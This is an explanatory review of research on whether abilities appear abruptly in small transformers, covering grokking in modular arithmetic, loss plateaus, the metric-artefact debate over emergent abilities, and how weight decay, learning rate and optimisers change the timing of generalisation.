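# Does reasoning emerge abruptly in small transformers? How training data and optimisers change the onset

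## What "abrupt" means and how it is measured

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. Researchers also train very small transformers from scratch on artificial tasks, such as arithmetic on a clock face or chains of invented facts, to watch how the ability to apply a rule develops. In some of these experiments, the network's answers to new questions stay near chance for a long time and then become almost perfect. In others they improve gradually, and sometimes a change in the training data or the training procedure turns one pattern into the other. Large language models also seem to gain some abilities suddenly. Researchers can easily retrain a small model hundreds of times to find out why, but no one can afford to do that with a large one.

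Whether a curve counts as abrupt depends on what it measures, what is on its horizontal axis, and how many training runs it includes.

### Training a small transformer

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (pieces of words or, in these experiments, single symbols) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its attention layers let each position in the sequence use information from earlier positions. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01.

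Training consists of many steps. In each step, the program computes the loss on a batch of examples, works out how a small change in each weight would affect that loss, and moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random starting weights and the order of its data, so two runs with the same design but different seeds can differ by chance. Training accuracy is the share of training examples that the network answers correctly, and test accuracy is the share it answers correctly among examples absent from the training set. The onset of an ability is the step at which a run first passes a stated threshold on a stated test.

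The optimiser is the rule for turning gradients (the measured effect of each weight on the loss) into updates, and the learning rate scales those updates. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, changes every weight in proportion to its gradient. AdamW rescales the change for each weight separately, using a running record of how large that weight's gradients have been. Muon treats a whole weight matrix at once. Any matrix update consists of directions (singular vectors), each with its own strength (singular value), and Muon keeps the directions but makes the strengths equal. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) describes this as replacing the update $U\Sigma V^\top$ with $UV^\top$. Muon approximates this with an iterative method called Newton–Schulz, as *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) explains.

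Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so favours solutions that need only small weights. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, mostly used a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 1, which takes a thousandth off each weight per step. Weight size also affects the speed of learning, because the same update changes a network less when its weights are large. The effective learning rate is the size of the update relative to the weights, and *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that raising it can make the onset earlier.

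### What counts as reasoning, and why the tasks are artificial

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) defines reasoning as the "induction and application of inference rules". The network has to learn a rule from examples and then apply it to new cases. This is a thin notion of reasoning, because the network gives only an answer and no argument, and a sceptic might prefer to call it generalisation. But anyone who knows exactly what was in the training set can check for it.

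That condition is the main reason researchers use artificial tasks. When a model is trained on text from the internet, nobody can be sure that the training data didn't include a test question or something close to it. Wang and colleagues generate random facts about entities that exist nowhere else, so the model can reach an unseen conclusion only by applying the rule. Power and colleagues train a network on equations of the form a ∘ b = c, with each number replaced by its own arbitrary symbol. Nothing indicates that the symbols stand for numbers, and the network has to fill in the missing entries of a table, much as one solves a Sudoku.

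It also helps to know the best possible solution. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, use tasks such as adding neighbouring numbers in a list, where they can tell which parts of the answer the network already gets right and which input positions it should use. But these tasks are far from ordinary language. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) objects that late generalisation of the kind Power and colleagues found has mostly appeared in small algorithmic datasets and becomes less extreme as the dataset grows.

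### Grokking and loss plateaus

Power and colleagues used the term "grokking" for when a network becomes accurate on unseen cases long after it has fitted its training set. In their best-known run, they trained a network on half of all possible equations for division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap round after 96 as hours do after 12. Training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but test accuracy barely moved before step 100,000 and approached the same level only near step 1,000,000. They deliberately made this an extreme case by leaving out weight decay, to show how late generalisation can begin.

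A fixed training set makes this possible. There are 9,312 such equations, so the network had 4,656 to learn. At the usual batch size of 512, a million steps is roughly 110,000 passes through them. A network can memorise that many answers. The puzzle in grokking is why it later does anything else, given that its training loss can barely fall any further.

In a loss plateau, by contrast, the training loss itself barely falls for a long stretch and then drops sharply. This can happen even when every example is new. Gopalani and Hu drew 256 fresh sequences at each step, each containing 16 numbers between 1 and 16. There are about 18 billion billion such sequences, so repeats hardly ever occur and memorising past answers would not help. Training loss and test loss are nearly equal, so the question is why the network takes so long to improve even on its training data. In their main example, the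 loss hardly moved between steps 50 and 150 and then fell to its optimum.

Loss plateaus and grokking are easy to confuse because in both, accuracy stays flat and then rises. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by training loss, which drops as ability improves at the end of a loss plateau but has already converged when ability improves in grokking. An explanation of grokking in which a general method replaces memorised answers doesn't directly apply to experiments that train on fresh data, because the model has no memorised answers to replace.

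Delay and suddenness are also separate properties. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* notes that researchers tend to regard a curve as more "grokking-like" when the gap between training and test performance is long, when training accuracy is near perfect, and when the test curve jumps. A curve could easily have a long gap without a jump.

### Three senses of "emergence"

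Much of the literature on sudden gains uses the word "emergence", which covers at least three claims. The first is that a single network's performance jumps at some step during training. The second is that when networks of different sizes are each trained to the end, small ones fail and large ones succeed. The third is that, with network size held fixed, performance jumps once the training set is large enough or contains enough distinct tasks.

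The best-known definition is based on model size. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In one of their examples, GPT-3's performance on three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. They plotted performance against compute, with parameter count as an alternative, but not against the amount of data, because many model families used the same number of training examples at every size. They also warned that the scale at which an ability emerges is not fixed, and that better data might lower it.

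All three kinds of jump can occur on the same tasks. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained 18,544 small transformers on ten problems such as binary addition and graph search, never repeating an example within a run. On six of the ten, the lowest loss achievable with a given amount of compute barely improved as compute increased over a wide range, then fell quickly. Sharp drops also appeared when they fixed the model size and varied only the amount of data, and within single training runs.

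A jump over steps could produce a jump over size. Suppose every network in a family jumps at some point in training, and larger networks jump sooner. If they all stop training after the same number of steps, those below a certain size will not have jumped yet. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) proposes a link of this kind as a hypothesis, in which grokking varies the training time at a fixed scale and emergence varies the scale at a fixed training time. But larger networks might succeed where small ones fail even if every one of them learned gradually. A jump over size alone is therefore no evidence about what happened during any one run, and an experiment on a single small network bears directly only on jumps over steps.

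### The time axis and the average

Many of these plots show training steps on a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold increase takes up the same width. This makes it possible to show events at step 1,000 and step 1,000,000 on one plot, but it compresses the later part of the run. In the division experiment of Power and colleagues, test accuracy climbs mostly between steps 100,000 and 1,000,000. On a logarithmic axis starting at 1, that range takes up the last sixth of the width, and the climb looks almost vertical. On an ordinary axis, it takes up 90 per cent. Generalisation took about a thousand times as many steps as memorisation, so the delay is real on either axis, but it is much less clear that the climb was sudden. The same caution applies to experiments on combining two facts.

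Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, raised this worry about earlier work on language models and looked for transitions in unscaled training time. They report one in a small model trained on text character by character. It showed up in statistics of the words the model produced, such as their average length and how many were correct, but not in the loss curves. This is evidence about vocabulary, which is quite different from applying a rule.

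Averaging across runs can produce the opposite error, making abrupt changes look gradual. If ten runs each jump from 0 to 100 per cent accuracy in a single step, the first at step 1,000, the second at step 2,000, and so on up to step 10,000, their mean accuracy rises by ten percentage points every thousand steps.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers of different sizes, using hundreds of random seeds, on additions of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the runs split into one group that mostly succeeded and another that mostly failed. As size increased, the most common score jumped, while the average score rose fairly smoothly because a growing share of runs succeeded. With the same data and settings, some seeds gave a sharp jump across sizes and others gave a nearly straight line. A plot with one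 run per size can therefore show either pattern by chance.

Averaging over examples has a similar effect. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue that the smooth loss curve of a language model is a sum of many sharp drops at different times, each on a different subset of the data or along a different direction in the weights. In a test on three-digit addition, grouping examples by their loss curves separated the digit positions. The skill of carrying a digit became visible only after they also split the loss by direction.

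It is better to find the onset in each run and then summarise across runs. Power and colleagues do this in one experiment, reporting the median number of steps to 99 per cent test accuracy over seven seeds. Reports should also state the threshold used to define onset. Baherwani and colleagues date an ability from the first saved checkpoint at which the correct token is the network's most probable guess, even if its probability is well below 1, so their onsets are not comparable with onsets at 99 per cent accuracy.

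### All-or-nothing scoring and the argument of Schaeffer and colleagues

Many tests give credit only for a completely correct answer. If an answer has ten tokens, and the network gets each one right with probability $p$ independently of the others, its exact-match accuracy is $p^{10}$. Raising $p$ from 0.50 to 0.80 increases exact-match accuracy from about 0.001 to 0.11, which looks nearly flat on most plots. Raising $p$ from 0.80 to 0.95 is an improvement half as large, but it increases exact-match accuracy from 0.11 to 0.60.

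This effect became the centre of a dispute in 2023, when Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the emergent abilities in the literature came from the researcher's choice of metric. They start from the observation that the loss of language models falls smoothly with size. Suppose a model with $N$ parameters has a loss per token of $(N/c)^{\alpha}$, with $c$ positive and $\alpha$ negative. Its probability of getting a token right is then

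$$p(N) = \exp\left(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\right),$$

which rises smoothly towards 1. Exact-match accuracy on an answer of $L$ tokens is roughly $p(N)^L$, and against a logarithmic size axis this looks like a sudden take-off. The expected number of wrong tokens is roughly $L(1-p(N))$, and that falls without any cliff. Tokens in a real answer are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the shape matched the published curves.

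They then rescored the arithmetic answers of four GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The ability appeared suddenly under exact match, but improved smoothly when they counted wrong tokens in the same outputs. With a larger test set, even the small models scored above chance on exact match, though their scores had been rounded down to zero on a smaller one. In BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed by hand occurred under two scores, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise.

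Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They measured the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved at model sizes where accuracy was still flat. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because abilities also emerged on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right. The multiple-choice grade used for such tasks still has a threshold, even when the answer is a single token. If the probability of the correct answer rises from just below that of its best rival to just above it, the score changes from 0 to 1. When Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities, the jumps disappeared for LaMDA, a Google language model.

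Their count of emergent abilities across BIG-Bench is weaker evidence. It uses a score that divides the total range of performance by the typical change between neighbouring model sizes. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of four models that reach 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent. These results score 8.5, well below the threshold of 100, though most people would call the last step a jump.

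Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the choice of metric creates the jump in some reported cases of emergent abilities, but they did not deny that language models could have such abilities. If the metric creates the jump, a continuous measure of the same outputs should rise smoothly. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), among others, found that for some abilities it does not, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some cases but not others.

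The same test works on small transformers, with training steps in place of model size. A loss plateau passes because the loss that drops at its end is already a continuous measure. Grokking needs more care because the usual evidence is an accuracy curve. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) shows that in linear networks, where an exact formula describes the whole course of training, the sharp rise in accuracy can be an artefact of the accuracy measure. This seems unlikely to fully explain grokking in modular arithmetic. If the model were slowly improving below a threshold while accuracy stayed flat, the test loss should fall during that period. In the division run of Power and colleagues, the test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall. This rules out the simplest version of the metric explanation for that run, but it does not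 show how sharp the eventual change was.

### Two kinds of unseen question

Test accuracy also depends on which unseen cases the test contains, especially when the task is to combine facts. In an example from Wang and colleagues, "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" are atomic facts, each a single stored relation. "Barack's wife was born in 1964" is an inferred fact, which follows from the two together.

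A question is a held-out combination if its inferred fact never occurs in training but both of its atomic facts occur in other combinations. For example, if Michelle is both Barack's wife and Craig's sister, the training set might include the name of Barack's wife's brother and the birth year of Craig's sister, but not the birth year of Barack's wife. Never-combined facts are atomic facts that occur in training only on their own, never as part of a longer chain. A network could answer held-out combinations with a method that works only for facts it was trained to combine, but questions built from never-combined facts are harder because they require a method that works for any fact the network has stored.

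Wang and colleagues included both tests in one design. They trained on every atomic fact but built the combined training examples from only 95 per cent of them. In their main experiment on chained facts, accuracy on held-out combinations of these facts eventually came close to perfect, while accuracy on combinations of the other 5 per cent stayed at zero. The same run had an onset on one test and none on the other. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found the same divide with facts about people written in ordinary sentences. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) includes an intermediate case, in which certain facts never appear as the second link of a training chain, to test whether practice in one position carries over to the other.

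The harder test is usually called "out of distribution", but papers use the term differently. Wang and colleagues reserve it for facts never combined in training and call held-out combinations "in distribution", as does *Grokking in the Wild* (2025). Other papers call any combination missing from the training set out of distribution, which would include the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues contrast in-distribution accuracy with accuracy on sums longer than any in training.

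## Modular arithmetic: generalisation long after memorisation

The unseen questions in modular arithmetic are all of the easier kind, new pairings of familiar numbers. A network trained on a fifth of the equations a + b = c modulo 97 sees each number about 19 times as a and about 19 times as b. Researchers understand grokking better on this task than on any other. They know which method the network eventually learns, but still disagree about why it learns it so late.

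### How much of the table the network sees

With weight decay, the delay is usually much shorter than in the million-step division run of Power and colleagues. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with weight decay on 20 per cent of the addition table modulo 97 (1,882 of 9,409 equations). Over five seeds, training accuracy reached 99 per cent by step 2,000 to 4,000, and test accuracy reached it between steps 32,000 and 80,000, a 2.5-fold difference due to the seed alone. A simpler network without attention layers, with its own well-chosen settings, took about as long on average. Manir and Rupa had earlier estimated a gap of more than two to one between the networks, which they now attribute to poor settings for the transformer.

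The share of the table used for training can matter far more. Power and colleagues measured its effect on a different task, combining permutations of five objects, which has 120 symbols and 14,400 equations. When the network trained on 25 to 30 per cent of the table, removing one percentage point increased the median time to onset by 40 to 50 per cent. Compounded over five points, that is a five- to eightfold increase. Memorising still took only 1,000 to 10,000 steps, and tended to get quicker with fewer equations to fit. With a large enough share of the table, training and test accuracy rise almost together, so grokking does not occur.

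*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fits a much gentler relationship, in which the delay is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the amount of data, so halving the data makes the delay about four times as long. The two results needn't conflict, since Power and colleagues found their steep rise just above the smallest share of data that allows generalisation at all. For some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, Power and colleagues' network memorised the training data but never generalised within the training budget, even when trained on 95 per cent of the table.

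### Addition on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examined how such a network does modular addition. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the addition table modulo 113, about 3,830 equations, using all of them at every step. The transformer memorised the equations quickly and generalised after around 10,000 steps. The researchers then reconstructed its method from its weights and found that it turns numbers into angles.

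Addition modulo 7 shows how this works on a smaller scale. If the numbers 0 to 6 are spaced evenly round a circle, starting with 0 at 0 degrees, they are 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees apart. Then 3 lies at 154.3 degrees and 5 at 257.1 degrees. These angles add up to 411.4 degrees, which is one full turn plus 51.4 degrees, the position of 1. This matches the arithmetic, since 3 + 5 = 8, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7.

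The network stores each number as the cosine and sine of its angle. It cannot add the angles directly, but its attention and feed-forward layers can multiply cosines and sines and combine the products, which has the same effect:

$$\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y$$

$$\sin(x+y)=\sin x\cos y+\cos x\sin y$$

In the example, the cosine of the sum is (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) = 0.62, the cosine of 51.4 degrees. The last layer then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(2π(8 − c)/7). The score is highest for c = 1, which is 8 mod 7, because the angle is then a full turn and its cosine is 1.

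| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, once round the circle | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Score after adding a second frequency | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

The second row of scores adds a copy of the calculation with every angle doubled, so that the seven numbers go twice round the circle. Both calculations peak at c = 1 but give different scores to the other answers, and the correct answer's lead grows from 0.38 to 1.60. Larger tables need the extra frequencies, because with 113 numbers the closest wrong answer scores only about 0.0015 less than the right one at any single frequency. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies, with the numbers going 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times round the circle.

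Nanda and colleagues tested this reading by altering the trained network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss sharply, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70 per cent, because the rest of the output was mostly noise.

They did not explain why training picks out particular frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains this for a two-layer network without attention. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies. The frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights grows exponentially faster than the others, until the neuron responds only to that frequency. A single neuron's score is still noisy, but the errors cancel across many neurons that share a frequency and have starting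 angles spread evenly round the circle. The derivation mainly covers networks trained on the whole addition table, so it explains how the network adds better than it explains why generalisation is delayed.

### What changes while test accuracy stays flat

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could check how far the method had developed in copies of the network saved earlier in training. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change steadily before the behaviour does. The restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output, and it falls as the generalising circuit improves. The excluded loss is the training loss when those five frequencies are removed, and it rises as the network comes to rely on the generalising circuit instead of memorised answers for the training questions.

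Up to step 1,400, the network memorised the training data. The training loss and the excluded loss both fell, and the network did not use the five frequencies. From step 1,400 to step 9,400, the generalising circuit formed. The excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, while training loss and test loss stayed flat. During the clean-up, from step 9,400 to step 14,000, the weights shrank sharply and the test loss suddenly dropped. Test accuracy had stayed low until then because the memorising circuit was still adding its own scores, which are useless for unseen pairs.

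The behaviour changed suddenly, but the mechanism behind it had been growing for 8,000 steps. This is the clearest demonstration that an abrupt gain in ability can come from gradual change inside a network. Even the sudden change took 4,600 steps, about a third of the training up to that point.

The demonstration is limited in practice because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, researchers usually derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues had to know the final five frequencies before they could see them forming, and they could not predict when the test loss would drop. Later work by He and colleagues revises the phases to memorisation followed by two stages of generalisation. In their account, the competition between frequencies already begins during memorisation, in a disturbed form. Weight decay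 then removes the remaining noise and sharpens the frequencies.

### Why the memorised answers lose out

The phases do not explain why the network changes its method. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, start from the fact that perfect accuracy doesn't bring the loss to zero. Raising the probability of the right answer from 0.99 to 0.999 still cuts the loss by a factor of ten. That takes larger output scores and therefore larger weights, but weight decay keeps shrinking the weights. Training settles where the two effects balance. Varma and colleagues call one circuit more efficient than another if it produces the same scores with less total weight, and training gradually shifts weight towards the more efficient circuit.

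A memorising circuit has to store something for nearly every additional equation, so it needs larger weights as the training set grows, whereas a generalising circuit handles new equations without any change. Memorising a handful of equations takes smaller weights than generalising, but there must be a critical dataset size at which the two circuits need equally large weights. Above that size, weight decay favours the generalising circuit. The onset is late because this circuit also takes longer to learn. When Varma and colleagues let both circuits develop at the same speed in a simplified simulation, the delay disappeared.

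Researchers used addition modulo 113 to measure separately how large a network's weights must be to reach a given score by memorisation and by the trigonometric method. Networks trained on random answers, which can only memorise, needed larger weights as the dataset grew. Networks that relied almost entirely on the trigonometric method needed weights of the same size for every dataset size.

Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had already generalised would lose this ability if it continued training on fewer equations than the critical size, because memorising would again become the more efficient method. They took networks that had learned the full table of 12,769 equations and continued training them on small subsets. Although the networks already answered every equation in these subsets correctly, test accuracy collapsed, to near zero for the smallest subsets, while training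 accuracy stayed perfect. The researchers call this "ungrokking". The subset size at which it began did not depend on the strength of the weight decay. They had predicted this too, since that strength doesn't affect which circuit is more efficient.

They expected that a network trained near the critical dataset size might settle on a mixture of both circuits. Of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 equations, at least six ended with middling test accuracy, and others stayed at that level for millions of steps before generalising fully.

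These results also show that the critical size isn't a single number. One network that started from random weights reached about 70 per cent test accuracy with around 2,000 equations, while networks that had first learned the full table kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues therefore call the concept of a critical size "oversimplified". For tasks that combine facts, Wang and colleagues propose the ratio of inferred to atomic facts as a better predictor than dataset size.

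A more serious difficulty is that the explanation depends on weight decay, which Power and colleagues did not use in their original million-step run. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) reports that a two-layer network trained with plain gradient descent groks consistently without weight decay or any other explicit regularisation. Varma and colleagues reply that gradient descent may itself weakly favour efficient circuits, which would also explain why the delay grows as weight decay gets smaller. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

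### From fixed features to learned ones

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, offer an explanation that does not need weight decay. It turns on the network's features, the quantities that its inner layers compute from the input. Early in training, a network can often fit its data while these hardly change. Its output then follows a straight-line approximation around the starting weights $w_0$:

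$$f(w,x)\approx f(w_0,x)+\nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0).$$

Here $x$ is the input, and the gradient $\nabla_w f$ acts as a fixed set of features that training only reweights. Kumar and colleagues call this phase "lazy". In the later "rich" phase, the features change to suit the task. If the initial features suit the task poorly, the network can fit the training set in the lazy phase and still fail on unseen questions. It then generalises only once it has learned better features.

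Modular addition fits this description well. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) proves that models with fixed features of this kind need a constant fraction of the addition table to generalise, however large the table. The network has to learn features to generalise from a smaller fraction.

To test their explanation, Kumar and colleagues multiplied the network's output by a constant, α. When α is large, tiny changes in the weights can fit the training answers, so the features barely change and the lazy phase lasts longer. A small α forces the features to change from the start. In Nanda and colleagues' one-layer transformer, reducing α to 0.15 almost eliminated the delay. Raising weight decay to 5 also removed it, and raising α from 0.5 to 1.4 then brought it back.

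The two accounts disagree most directly about the size of the weights. If the generalising circuit takes over because it needs less weight, total weight should fall as the network generalises. In many experiments it does. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* found that the median run's weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) was 42 per cent as large when it generalised as when it had memorised. But when Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23, with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, its weights grew while it grokked, which circuit efficiency in its original form cannot explain.

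The lazy-to-rich account also has gaps. It gives no reason to expect that a network that has learned good features would lose them when the training set shrinks. Varma and colleagues predicted this loss before they observed it. Kumar and colleagues also found that weight decay makes the transformer of Nanda and colleagues depart from the straight-line approximation very early, yet the transformer still generalises late. They conclude that the change from lazy to rich training is sufficient for grokking but not necessary.

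Both explanations can be partly right. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) combines them mathematically. The network first moves quickly to the solution available with fixed features, then its weights slowly shrink, which leads it to a solution with learned features. In this account, weight decay triggers or speeds up the change of features. The account fits transformers trained with weight decay but does not cover runs in which the weights grow. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* still describes the causal role of weight size as unclear.

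### Networks that generalise before they memorise

Both accounts assume that memorising is faster than finding the rule. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured the two speeds separately by training transformers of many sizes on half of the modular division table. To time memorising, they trained each network on an equal number of random answers. In small networks, generalising was faster than memorising and there was no delay, even when the network had ample room to store every answer.

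Larger networks memorised and generalised faster, but memorising sped up more. Memorising time depended almost entirely on how much of a network's storage capacity the answers filled. Song and Ye's fitted curve gives about 37 passes through the data when the answers fill a tenth of the capacity and about 3,100 when they fill half. Grokking began at roughly the network size where memorising became faster than generalising, though with a consistent offset.

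The same curves implied that for primes above about 168, where half of the table is a large training set, no network size would show a delay in every run. Song and Ye then tested 197 and 199, and no size did. Whether a network memorises before it learns the rule depends on its size and on how much there is to memorise, whereas in the usual account memorisation always comes first.

### Simplification, and machines without neurons

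*Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes grokking as a simplification of the whole network. The team trained a 48-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97 and examined it at four points during training. At step 1,000, when it had memorised the training set, attention heads throughout the network affected its answers. By step 100,000, the team could bypass the middle 16 layers with almost no loss of accuracy. To measure the network's complexity, they also rounded its weights to four levels and estimated the length of the shortest program that could generate the resulting patterns. This estimate dropped steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, as the network began to generalise.

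Some evidence suggests that simplification doesn't cause generalisation, even though the two coincide. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026), compression of the weight matrices into fewer directions, one measure of simplification, began only after test accuracy had started to rise in all 45 runs. Forcing the matrices to use few directions did not make generalisation start earlier. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) proposes a different measure as an early signal of generalisation, based on how evenly a network's internal activity spreads over different directions.

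Zhang and colleagues also built a non-neural model that shows a similar late jump. It learns a table of frequency weights and deletes those that fall below a threshold. They acknowledge that the jump comes from this built-in penalty on complexity, so the model illustrates their hypothesis but does not test it.

Earlier non-neural results are more informative. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting curves. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) reported it for modular arithmetic in a kernel machine, which predicts answers from the similarity between examples. This machine has no neurons and does not use gradient descent. It repeatedly fits the training data and then adjusts its features according to which changes in the input most affect its output. The features it learned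 implement the trigonometric method that Nanda and colleagues had found in a transformer. They improved for some time while neither training loss nor test loss did.

*Emergence in non-neural models* concludes that neither weight size nor circuit efficiency can explain grokking in general, which favours explanations based on feature learning. But efficiency may still matter in transformers trained with weight decay, where shrinking the training set made networks return to memorising.

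## Changing the optimiser on the same arithmetic task

The onset depends on how the network is trained as well as on the size of the training set. With the same equations and network, changing the weight decay, learning rate or optimiser can bring the onset forward to a few hundred steps or delay it past the end of the run. Some of these experiments also bear on the dispute over whether shrinking weights cause generalisation or merely accompany it.

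### Weight decay and the length of the delay

Weight decay of strength λ multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate. A weight that receives no other updates therefore halves in about 0.69/(ηλ) steps, which is about 690 steps when η = 0.001 and λ = 1, and about 6,900 when λ = 0.1. If weight decay drives the change from memorised answers to a general method, the delay between fitting the training set and generalising should be roughly inversely proportional to λ.

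Manir and Rupa found almost exactly this in a four-layer network without attention. They trained it with SGD on 20 per cent of the addition table modulo 97, using three seeds at each strength.

| Weight decay | Runs that generalised | Mean delay (steps) | Decay × delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | – | – |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 | 19 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 | 22 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 | 23 |
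| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 | 25 |
| 0.002 | 0 of 3 (never fitted the training set) | – | – |

The decay grows twentyfold between the second row and the fifth, while the product in the last column barely changes. The results for their transformer, trained with AdamW, were less consistent. The mean delay over three seeds fell from about 203,000 steps at a decay of 0.1 to 35,000 at 0.5, then showed no clear trend up to 5, where it was 24,000. They took 5 as the best value, but when they repeated that setting with five seeds, the mean was 50,800 steps, no better than the five-seed mean at a decay of 1. Three seeds were therefore too few to identify the best decay, although they were enough to detect a tenfold effect.

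Two theories from 2026 derive the inverse relation. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, starts from the fact that a network with more weights than it needs can change some of them without changing any training answer. Some of these changes do affect its answers to unseen questions. The training loss exerts no force in those directions, so weight decay alone moves the network along them. For a linear model with squared loss and momentum β (the share of each update that carries over to the next), the number of steps needed to shrink this hidden component from size $s_0$ to size $s$ is approximately

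$$k \approx \frac{1-\beta}{\eta\lambda}\,\log\frac{s_0}{s}.$$

Kim tested the formula on addition modulo 17, training a two-layer network on 158 equations with 27 combinations of learning rate, decay and momentum and a single seed. Among the runs that reached 90 per cent test accuracy, the onset was proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ), with a fitted exponent of 1.01 where exact proportionality would give 1. Inside the network, however, the component that should have shrunk at the predicted rate shrank several times more slowly, which suggests that the network's features were changing in the meantime.

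Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, put that change of features at the centre. In their account, weight decay holds the network's outputs slightly short of their targets even after every training answer is correct. For a network with one hidden layer and squared loss, the share of each component of the answer that stays missing is

$$\frac{2\lambda}{\Lambda+2\lambda},$$

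where Λ measures how readily the current features can express that component. If Λ equals 2λ, half of the component is missing. If it is a hundred times larger, only about 1 per cent is. So the remaining error is concentrated in whatever the network represents badly, and this error keeps training the features that would represent it better. The process runs at a speed set by ηλ, which again gives a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ).

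Pracher and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 23, training networks without attention at 7,560 combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and one-block transformers at another 1,890. The onset followed the inverse law in both. But they acknowledge that linear models obey the same law even though their features never change. We therefore can't tell from the timing of the onset whether weight decay mainly removes memorised answers or mainly helps to build new features.

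### Too little and too much

Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, tested 13 strengths of weight decay on a four-layer transformer with 0.82 million weights, using 10 to 30 seeds at each strength, for 210 runs in total. The transformer trained on half of the addition table modulo 97. It hardly ever generalised when the decay was below about 0.016. Between 0.1 and 2, at least nine runs in ten generalised, and the twentyfold increase in decay made the onset 13 times earlier, moving it from 1,090 epochs (passes through the training set) to 83. This change is smaller than under the inverse law, and Verma's fitted exponent is 0.757, with decay measured from the lower threshold. At a decay of 10, training failed and all the attention heads ended up with identical patterns.

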